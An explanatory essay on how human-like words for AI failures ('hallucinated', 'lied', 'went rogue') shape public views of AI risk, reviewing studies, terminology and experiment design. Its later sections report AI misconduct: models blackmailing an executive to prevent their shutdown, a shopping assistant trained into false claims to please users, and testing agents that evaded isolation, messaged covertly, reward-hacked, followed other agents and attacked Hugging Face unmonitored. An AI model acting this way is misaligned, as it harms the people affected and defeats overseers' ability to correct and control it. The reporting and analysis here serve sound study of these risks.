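# Describing AI Failures in Human Terms and Its Effect on Public Views of AI Risk

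## What it means to describe an AI failure in human terms

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human. People do it with pets, storms and cars, and now with artificial intelligence (AI), above all with chatbots. Most chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything a user types. When one of these systems fails, reporters, users and engineers often use words for human failings. They may say that a chatbot "hallucinated" or "lied" when it outputs a court case that never existed, or that a coding program "panicked" or "went rogue" when it deletes a company's database.

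Critics think describing AI in human terms does harm. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that it oversells the technology and draws attention away from the people responsible for its output. Their argument depends partly on the claim that readers see an AI system differently when a writer describes it in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, point out that critics mostly assume this effect and that few researchers have tested it.

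### Framing, design and mind attribution

Writers use anthropomorphic framing when they describe a system in words normally reserved for people, such as "decided" or "lied". Developers use anthropomorphic design when they give a system human-like features, such as a name, a voice or the pronoun "I". Mind attribution is a reader's or user's belief that a system has mental capacities such as intention, understanding or feeling.

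Suppose a travel company names its booking assistant Maya and programs it to display "I'm so sorry, I got that wrong" after an error. Those choices are design. A reporter who writes that Maya panicked is framing the error, and a customer who believes Maya feels bad about it is attributing a mind to the assistant. Design, framing and mind attribution can each occur without the others. For example, a reporter can write that a nameless script "panicked", and a customer can swear at Maya without believing it has a mind.

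Researchers use different terms for the same distinctions. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) separates "anthropomorphization by description" from anthropomorphization by design, and reserves "anthropomorphism" for the process in the perceiver's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologists' term "mind perception" for the broader process of attributing mental capacities to anything. Psychologists often divide those capacities into agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure and other feelings. Someone can attribute a lot of agency to a chatbot but no experience.

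Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robotics researchers use "anthropomorphism" both for how human a robot looks and for what people read into it. When pooled studies show a benefit from "anthropomorphism", nobody can tell whether the robot's features or the observers' beliefs produced it. In their example, a robot with human-like eyes backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened and another that it is politely giving way, even though the design is the same. Phillips and de Visser note that the anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of ratings for robots, also mixes items about appearance with items about attributed qualities.

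*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and Egede, 2025) classifies human-like expressions using cases of people interacting with these technologies. It is evidence about design because it concerns the text a system outputs. Hou and colleagues distinguish designs from descriptions with some care, yet they list this taxonomy among studies of how AI systems are described. This doesn't affect their experiment. Confusing the two is a bigger problem when a writer treats a finding about design as proof of the effects of framing. Inie and colleagues, for example, recount an experiment in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots had unanimously given to a simple visual task. That result concerns children in a room with physical robots, so it is little evidence of how the verb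 in a headline affects an adult.

Even the step from framing to mind attribution needs its own evidence. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe two studies of industrial robots by Kopp and colleagues. Factory workers who read that the robot "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break perceived robots as more human-like than did workers who read that "UR-5" had been switched to idle mode. The effect did not reappear among technology students. The students may have known more about robots, but the two studies also used somewhat different methods, so the reason is uncertain. (The first text also gave the robot a name, which makes it hard to credit the verb alone.)

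### One failure in four versions

Hou and colleagues sort anthropomorphic wording along two dimensions. The first is how strongly the verb is associated with people. For example, "crafting" content sounds more human than "producing" it. The second is whether the sentence presents the AI as the one acting (agent wording) or as a tool that people or companies use (instrument wording). They count a description as non-anthropomorphic only if it avoids both the human verb and the agent role.

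A hypothetical failure shows how the dimensions combine. A traveller holds two bookings, one to Lisbon and one to Oslo, and types a request to cancel the Oslo one. The travel company's assistant, which runs without staff checking each step, sends the airline a cancellation for Lisbon, and the airline releases the seat.

| | Verb strongly tied to people | Verb less tied to people |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as agent** | The assistant considered the request and decided on the cancellation of the Lisbon flight. | The assistant processed the request and issued the cancellation of the Lisbon flight. |
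| **AI as instrument** | The company used the assistant to consider the request and decide on the cancellation of the Lisbon flight. | The company used the assistant to process the request and issue the cancellation of the Lisbon flight. |

The core facts are the same in all four cells. A request came in, and a cancellation for Lisbon went out. The company could check each of these facts against its logs.

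The logs would not show whether the assistant "considered" or "decided" anything. A writer who uses those verbs in their ordinary sense adds the claim that the assistant recognised both flights as options and chose one. A reader may also infer that it understood what the traveller wanted and chose badly. Words for mental failure also imply mental abilities. Bender and Inie give the example of "ignore", which implies that whatever ignored something could have paid attention to it instead.

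The top and bottom rows differ in how clearly they show who is responsible. The agent versions leave out the company, so a reader has to infer that it chose the software and let it run unchecked. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a product with known limits.

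But instrument wording has its own problem, which critics of anthropomorphic language discuss less. "The company used the assistant to issue the cancellation of the Lisbon flight" can suggest that the company wanted that flight cancelled, which is false. No version explains why the error happened.

This complicates experiments, because a change of wording can also change what readers learn. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of a text about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. In the human-terms version, the systems influence what people buy, whereas in the plainer version, companies use the systems to influence what people buy. Readers of the plainer version might hold companies more responsible simply because it mentions them.

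The agent dimension is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. English sentences need a subject, and people say that a printer jams or a server returns a page without imagining that it has a mind. Hou and colleagues accept "the model outputs an answer" as a plain replacement for "the model answers", although the model is the grammatical subject of both. Inie and colleagues met the same difficulty and counted a verb as anthropomorphic only if it suggested some intention or independence.

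Their scheme has four categories, which cut across the two dimensions:

- **Cognizer.** The writer presents the machine as something that perceives or thinks, with verbs such as "know", "believe" and "decide". *The assistant thought the traveller meant Lisbon.*
- **Agency.** The machine acts with some independence: it "monitors", "collects" or "chooses". *The assistant picked the wrong flight.*
- **Biological metaphor.** The writer borrows words from living bodies, such as "neurons" and "synapses". *The assistant's neural network misfired.*
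- **Communicator.** Users "ask" the machine things and it "tells" them things in return. *The assistant told the traveller that the Oslo flight was cancelled.*

The categories overlap, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge. "Decide" presents the machine as both a thinker and an agent, and "see" is a biological metaphor as well as a claim about perception. To make the sorting less subjective, they looked verbs up in FrameNet, a database that records the roles each word assigns to other parts of a sentence. If a verb gives its subject the role of "Cognizer", a writer who makes software the subject is attributing thought to it.

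The categories also differ in how much they imply. "Neural network" is a standard technical term, and an engineer can use it without believing anything about minds. "Lied" is at the other extreme. Bender and Inie hold that communication words such as this imply that the system can understand communication and choose how to take part in it. If the assistant displayed "Your Oslo flight is cancelled" while the flight was still booked, the message was false, but calling it a lie also implies that the assistant intended to deceive.

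### Why people describe machines this way

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its main script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* how simple the method was. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up around them and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, a rule could find "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me", discard the opening words, and return "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work the same way with any other verb in place of "hate".

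A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum thought that people made the same assumption about the program, crediting it with knowledge and insight that were really "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Freire and colleagues define the ELIZA effect, named after the program, as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a computer program than its mechanisms justify. It was easy to judge what ELIZA's mechanisms justified, since anyone could read its rules. This is harder with a modern language model, because researchers only partly understand its inner workings and its abilities go far beyond ELIZA's. Freire and colleagues caution that a psychological description of an AI system is not necessarily a mistake. They also warn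 that better performance could strengthen the effect without making the attributions any more justified.

A broader explanation comes from the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to animated AI characters, summarises the factors:

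- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know a great deal about being human and use that knowledge to interpret other things, especially when something looks or sounds human.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to predict and control what is around them, and an account in terms of intentions offers a handle on behaviour that they cannot otherwise explain.
- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack company, or want more of it, are more inclined to find it in things.

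A feature such as eyes or a voice is enough to trigger the first factor by bringing the idea of a person to mind, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research. The second factor is the most directly relevant to failures. Customers don't look for an explanation when a booking assistant works, but they do when it cancels the wrong flight. Most can't explain the error mechanically, so they say "it misunderstood me". Petersen and Almor also predict from the theory that people who know more about AI should rely less on explanations in human terms, because they have other ways of making sense of what it does.

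People can describe a machine's failure in human terms without a settled belief that it has a mind. Petersen and Almor cite the view that people can explain an object's behaviour in human terms even when the explanation contradicts what they say they believe. So when a traveller says "it misunderstood me" or a reporter writes "it panicked", the wording is only weak evidence that they think the machine has a mind.

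### Trust, blame, forgiveness and concern

Critics of human wording, and some defenders of human-like design, make predictions about four outcomes. Trust is willingness to rely on a system. Researchers measure it by asking people or by watching whether they follow the system's advice. Blame, or responsibility attribution, is how people divide the fault for a harm among the AI, its maker and its user. Forgiveness is the recovery of trust, goodwill or willingness to use a system after it has failed. Concern is worry about what more advanced AI might do, including the possibility that people lose control of a system and can no longer correct it or switch it off.

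Trust, blame, fear and forgiveness need not rise and fall together. If the word "decided" leads a reader to credit the booking assistant with judgement, the reader may trust it more, taking the Lisbon error for a rare lapse by a capable agent. The same reader may also blame the assistant more, since a thing with judgement can be at fault, and blame the company less. They may worry more about such a machine controlling something bigger than flights. Forgiveness could go either way. The reader may forgive the assistant as they would a colleague who made an honest mistake, or resent it because they think it lied, which nobody would think of a faulty ticket machine. These are conjectures, but they show why a finding about trust cannot replace one about blame or fear.

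The way researchers ask about blame also matters, because a shift might appear on one measure and not on another. Hou and colleagues had participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties, so one party could move up only if another moved down. Petersen and Almor had participants rate the AI, the company and the patients separately from 1 to 100, so a participant could blame all of them heavily or none of them much.

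### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the direct evidence on wording comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a short story, randomly assign each participant one version, and ask everyone the same questions. In Petersen and Almor's story, a language model named "Dr. A.I." gave dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital. One group read a version that presented the AI as an agent, and the other read a version that presented it as an instrument. The researchers recruited 157 students and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the key details, leaving 122.

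Random assignment puts people who already distrust AI, or who know a lot about it, in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a difference in the average answers larger than chance would produce probably comes from the text. Comparing readers of different newspapers could not establish that, since people choose their newspapers. But these experiments are artificial, because participants read about an invented failure that did them no harm and usually answer within minutes, while the public encounters words like "hallucinate" over years.

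An experiment can fail to find a difference that exists. Suppose an experimenter splits 122 readers evenly between two versions, and their ratings of the machine's responsibility vary as much as they did in the "Dr. A.I." study, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 35 × √(1/61 + 1/61), or about 6.3 points. Even if the averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −12 to +12 points, so the result would be consistent with a true shift of ten points. An experiment of this size would detect such a shift only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 190 readers in each group.

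Averages can also hide effects. In the "Dr. A.I." study, ratings of the AI's responsibility clustered around 0, 50 and 100. If a wording change pushed some readers towards 100 and others towards 0, the average could stay the same.

A conventional significance test cannot separate "no effect" from "not enough data". A Bayes factor can help. It is a ratio:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

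A Bayes factor of 5 means that the results are five times as probable if wording makes no difference as they are if it does. A value near 1 means that the results are about equally probable either way. Researchers must specify which effect sizes they consider plausible, and a different choice can change the answer. Hou and colleagues, who found little immediate effect of human wording on views of AI, therefore repeated their analysis with narrower and wider assumptions. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave a separate group articles that warned openly of catastrophe. Those articles did change opinions, which makes insensitive questions a less likely explanation for the main result. Hou and colleagues do not conclude that the effect of wording is exactly zero, and they leave open that a small effect could build up over repeated exposure or matter across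 a very large audience.

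## "Hallucination" and the other names for false output

"Hallucination" is now the usual name for false content that an AI system presents as fact. People encounter the word often, so it is an obvious one to examine if repeated exposure to human wording changes how they see AI. Critics object to what the word implies about the machine, but the alternatives they propose have implications too.

### How the word came to mean false output

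Computer scientists used "hallucination" decades before chatbots became popular, and not always for a fault. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces the word to a 1982 work on text processing, where it meant "complete mis-analyses" that a program produced without any sign that they were wrong. In image processing, researchers in 1985 and 1999 used it for something they wanted. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face, for example, has to invent detail that the camera never recorded, and that detail can be useful.

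The negative sense later took over in image research too. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes captioning programs that reported objects missing from the picture, and translation programs whose output was fluent but unrelated to the original sentence. The 1982 example predates the blog post popularly credited with originating the term, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in 2015 about a language model that had invented a link. The post may have helped to spread the term. In 2021 Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true".

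OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the word "hallucination" soon reached the general public. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023 and reported a 46% rise in searches for it. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 records that defined the term for language models, but the definitions did not agree. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT.

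Some of the disagreements change what counts as a hallucination. In research on automatic summaries, the word usually covers anything that the source document does not support. Adding a correct date that is missing from the document then counts as a hallucination, but repeating the document's own mistake does not. Researchers who use different definitions could therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same system.

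### How false output arises

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Training rewards the model for predicting text well, so it learns to make plausible guesses even where it has little information. If a lawyer asks for a famous precedent, the likeliest continuation is usually also true, but for an obscure one the model may have learned what citations look like without learning the right one, and the likeliest continuation may be a case that never existed. Later training can teach a model to decline such questions. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that Claude had internal circuits that made it decline by default. Other activity switched these circuits off when the model had enough information to answer.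 Some false answers arose when the circuits were switched off by mistake, for instance when the model recognised a person's name but had little information about the person.

### What each name implies

Suppose the lawyer's chatbot outputs a citation to a nonexistent case. The five common names for this failure have different implications, at least if readers take the words in their everyday sense.

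| Name | Perception | Intention | Concern for truth | Normal state of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | It perceives things, and this time perceived something absent | None to mislead | It was trying to get the facts right | Reliable, with occasional breakdowns |
| **Confabulation** | None needed, though it suggests a memory with gaps | None to mislead | It takes its own account to be true | Remembers correctly, except where there are gaps |
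| **Fabrication** | None | Often a deliberate invention | It knows or ignores that the content is invented | No clear implication |
| **Bullshit** | None | To impress or persuade, on some accounts | None | The same whether the output is true or false |
| **Error** | None | None | None, only a standard that the output failed to meet | Usually meets the standard, though the word implies this only weakly |

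ZDNET's *Stop saying AI 'hallucinates'* explains that some psychologists prefer "confabulation" because it refers to false assertions, while "hallucination" refers to conscious perception. "Confabulation" fits chatbots better, since their output consists of assertions. But the word is also used for a symptom of memory disorders, so it still applies a human diagnosis to AI.

Maleki and colleagues favour "fabrication", partly because it has no link to mental illness, but the word can imply lying. It can also simply mean manufacturing, as when a factory fabricates steel parts, but most readers will probably think first of a witness fabricating an alibi. Whether words for deliberate misconduct ever suit an AI system is a separate question.

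"Error" assumes the least. Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News, in *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, that it is more precise to say the model "made an error". But the word is also vaguer, since a misspelled name is an error too. A writer can avoid both the assumptions and the vagueness by describing the output, as in "the chatbot cited a case that does not exist".

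Another proposed term attributes the mistake to the user instead of the machine. Freire and colleagues report that Mills and Angell propose "AI mirage" because an appearance of understanding or reliability misleads the user. The term likens the user to a traveller who misjudges what is in the desert, and it does not imply that the machine perceives anything. It fits well when a lawyer trusts a false citation, but less well when the lawyer checks the citation and finds that it is false, because the citation is still there after the lawyer stops believing it.

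### Four objections to "hallucination"

One objection to "hallucination" rests on its medical meaning, which is experiencing something that is not there. Critics say a language model has no senses or experiences, so it cannot hallucinate, and the word wrongly implies that it has an inner life. Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and colleagues made a version of this argument in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* and added that AI errors come from data and prompts. The claim about senses needs qualifying now that many models process photographs and sound, but processing a photograph does not establish that a model experiences anything, and an invented citation is no evidence of experience.

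The best reply is that "hallucination" has become a dead metaphor, an expression that people use without thinking of its original meaning. Nobody who hears that a laptop has a virus concludes that the laptop is alive. LaCroix and colleagues reject the term, but they offer some support for this reply. They observe that people accept "LLMs hallucinate" as common knowledge, while anyone who denies it has to explain what they mean. They also quote a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive says that AI models hallucinate less than humans. The headline applies the AI meaning to people, which suggests that this meaning is well established.

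LaCroix and colleagues instead think that both the human and technical meanings of "hallucination" stay active, so a speaker can benefit from the human association and retreat to the technical definition when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting" and say it need not be deliberate. Their argument is philosophical, and the headlines they cite show that journalists use the word but don't show what readers infer from it. Engineers who use the word daily may also no longer notice the metaphor, while people who meet it for the first time may still do so.

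A second criticism is that "hallucination" makes a normal product of the system look like a breakdown. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make this criticism in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, using Macbeth's vision of a dagger as a contrast. Macbeth's eyes are normally reliable because they connect him to the world, but they fail when he sees the dagger. The philosophers argue that a chatbot uses the same predictive process for true and false sentences, and that nothing in this process checks the result against the world.

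They also think the word encourages the wrong fixes. If a chatbot misperceived its sources, connecting it to better ones should solve the problem. Their 2024 paper cites tests in which GPT-4, connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, improved only moderately and often failed to put problems in a form the software could use. Those tests date from 2023, so they cannot show how well current systems use outside sources.

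Although a model's true and false outputs come from the same process, some false outputs may still be malfunctions. A satellite navigation device runs the same calculation whether its signal is strong or weak, but its position estimate is less reliable when the signal is weak, and the device can measure the difference. Anthropic's findings about Claude suggest something similar. If a mechanism normally stops the model from answering without enough information, then some invented answers are breakdowns of that mechanism. "Hallucination" is still a misleading term because it implies perception, though it is reasonable to imply a lapse in those cases.

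Other critics say that the word makes the fault seem less serious. We don't blame people for hallucinating because they don't choose to, but companies choose how to train a chatbot and when to release it. If readers excuse the chatbot as they would a person, the company escapes criticism. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* makes this argument, saying that the metaphor presents a fabrication as an almost charming human quirk.

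The first two steps are plausible, but the transfer is a guess about readers. They might equally conclude that a company should not sell advice from something that hallucinates, and "error" may sound even milder than "hallucination". The word also does not prevent institutions from holding companies responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, a case that *New sources of inaccuracy* lists among the consequences of AI hallucinations. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal applies legal rules, though, so its decision reveals little about how ordinary readers assign blame.

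The last objection is that the word may harm patients. Hallucinations are a symptom of schizophrenia and other illnesses, and Østergaard and colleagues argue that using the word for a machine's defects associates these illnesses with unreliability and may undo work against stigma. One can reply that healthy people also hallucinate, for example while falling asleep, and that the claim of harm needs evidence. But the dead-metaphor reply is weaker here, because someone who has hallucinations may still hear the original meaning after everyone else has stopped noticing it. "Delusion" and "confabulation" raise the same problem, as Maleki and colleagues point out, while "error" and "false citation" do not.

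### "Bullshit" and indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, while a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks et al. distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

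They argue that ChatGPT's output is soft bullshit whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text, not true text. It is indifferent to truth in both cases, so they conclude that it is bullshitting even when its output is correct.

The first branch may apply too broadly, since a calculator also has no intention to convey truths, and nobody calls its sums bullshit. Hicks and colleagues anticipate a similar objection about rocks and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion and is built to persuade. But a calculator's display also looks like an assertion, so the difference must be what the designers aimed for. *The Polite Liar* (2025) bases its definition on this point, so any process that rewards convincing assertions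 regardless of their accuracy counts as producing bullshit, even if there is no bullshitter.

On that definition, whether a model bullshits depends on its training, which researchers can study. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure called the Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it asserts that statement to a user. An index near 0 means the model's assertions are closely related to its "internal beliefs", and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. A model that asserts falsehoods it rates as probable is making honest mistakes and scores low. A model that consistently lies also scores low, but its r is negative because it asserts the opposite of what it believes.

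Liang and colleagues also tested a shopping assistant in 3,600 scenarios. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's information on the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out or left it open. When the information left it open, the small model Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training on human feedback and 84.5% after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the information ruled the feature out, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers' estimates of the model's beliefs suggested that training had made it less committed to reporting the facts without making it much more confused about them.

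This is good evidence that some training makes "bullshit" a fitting description, but poor evidence that all language models bullshit all the time. Before the training, the same model correctly reported that the information was missing in 62.3% of the open cases, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks where only correct answers earn a reward, which should discourage bullshit. The experiment used small models and one kind of reward, and it measured "belief" as a probability extracted from the model's answers.

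"Bullshit" also describes AI in human terms. Liang and colleagues explicitly treat AI systems as agents with effective beliefs and intentions. The Scientific American article argues that calling ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" helps stop people from attributing human features to it, but offers no experimental evidence. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the label has implausible implications and undermines efforts in education to reduce harm from AI tools.

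### No direct test of the label

Most of these arguments assume that readers respond to the name itself. No published experiment appears to have described the same false output under different names and then measured trust or blame. Hou and colleagues mention "hallucination" as an example of the wording that worries critics, but neither of their two texts about language models contains the word, and their questions about responsibility use "incorrect information" and "mistakes" instead. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares users' reactions to factual errors, biased answers and hallucinations, but these are different failures, not different names for the same one. The claims that "hallucination" excuses companies and that "bullshit" would make users more careful are therefore untested.

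A fairly simple direct test would have three groups read the same full account of the lawyer's false citation, followed by a sentence saying that the chatbot had "hallucinated" the case, "fabricated" it or "made an error", depending on the group. Researchers could then ask readers how far they would rely on the chatbot, how much they blamed the lawyer, the company and the AI, and whether they thought the chatbot sees or experiences anything. If "hallucinated" did not raise ratings of the chatbot's perception or experience, even among people new to the term, that would support the dead-metaphor reply. The test would need about 570 readers, based on the earlier estimate of 190 per group for a ten-point shift in blame, and more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

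## "Lying", "scheming" and "going rogue": are these words accurate?

One false citation is weak evidence of intent. Words such as "lied" are easier to defend when the system is an agent, a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can send a threat, create a false identity or break into a company's computers, sometimes against its instructions. Reporters then write that it schemed, lied or went rogue.

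### A blackmail test and the evidence for "scheming"

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, managed email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

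"Blackmail" is a fair name for the message, which combined a demand with a threat and would have alarmed a real executive whatever had produced it. "Scheming" is a stronger claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what developers or users want. A threat made openly to its target doesn't show that the model had such a goal or was hiding it. The researchers who designed the scenario had also left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. The model might have been continuing the story in the way the thousands of thrillers in its training data made most likely.

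Anthropic has some evidence against the last explanation, that the model was acting out a story it recognised as fiction. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If it had been acting out a story, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. But the researchers did not control what the model wrote, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

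Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan or signed separately for the water and the bird, and it is impossible to tell which from a single observation.

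The blackmail test is stronger evidence than an anecdote because Anthropic repeated it many times and varied the conditions, but the theory behind calling the behavior scheming is weaker. Someone who says that the model schemed should be able to state what goal it was pursuing and what result would have shown that it had no such goal, and a high rate of blackmail in one scenario isn't enough to determine either.

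Similar conduct has occurred outside the laboratory. In a case that Anthropic (2026) cites, a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an agent's code contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to press for a different decision.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw to find a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared server, and eventually reached Hugging Face.

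None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct code by cheating. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they posted a warning that the grading program might also check how they had found the code. Many agents therefore went on attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's grading program contained no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

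OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. It also says it failed to apply its usual monitoring to these tests, and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related server failure in July did not know the board existed.

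The agents acted differently from one another. OpenAI published extracts from their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. One agent called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Another stopped because its task did not cover an attack on an outside company, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's account is mostly technical, but it describes this agent in human terms, as having "forgot its initial qualms".

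In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" and wrote that they had sought information to "cheat the evaluation". A day later, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed a stronger phrase, "went rogue", to the company, but the July 21 statement does not contain the word "rogue".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue" because the agents reached Hugging Face's network without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. "Went rogue" is therefore accurate if it means only that nobody approved the attack, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that a program escaped and is now running somewhere else.

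"Going rogue" can also suggest that the controls were sound until the machine broke them. Several organisations disclosed similar incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that their causes differed. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident. Martin said that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

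### The dispute over "civilizations"

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published an independent report on the same day as OpenAI's. Together the two reports were nearly 130 pages long. Within days the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold them "in plain English" as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations". He compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and called others "brave comrades".

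About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the argument concerned Patel's use of "sacrifice". Some agents had written that their attempts were already spoiled because a grading program would detect that they had cheated. They offered to end their runs so that the others could learn how the program worked. One wrote, "Sacrifice rational". Patel acknowledges the objection that these agents had nothing left to lose, but responds by citing the log of an agent that weighed its remaining budget before agreeing.

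Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports Seth's concerns that Patel's framing could distract people from OpenAI's lax testing and persuade some of them that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini said that the agents had not wanted to escape or sacrifice themselves, and blamed a race between companies in which security slows everyone down.

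Seth's comparison with water shows that a process can reach a result without wanting it. But water doesn't climb a ridge to reach a lower valley beyond it. The agents took many steps, such as collecting passwords, that were useful only for later steps, and they rebuilt their message board by a different method after OpenAI wiped it. An explanation of their behavior has to account for that flexibility, whether or not it involves wants.

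Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without words for intention and collaboration, and that the danger of losing control was the same whatever people called it. Platformer complained that people who dismiss AI risk argue about definitions and neglect the underlying problem. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding all such comparisons, but warned that AI psychology differs from human psychology in important ways. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Roon's remarks in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) and largely agreed, despite thinking it vanishingly unlikely that AI systems are sentient. But Cowen advised great care in talking this way to the public.

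Roon also corrected Patel on a point of fact. Patel had written that he doubted the agents had copied themselves out of OpenAI, but that the public evidence did not rule it out. Roon replied that the machines the agents took over did not have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A reader who missed this correction could misjudge the danger, and removing every "comrade" and "civilization" would not have prevented that.

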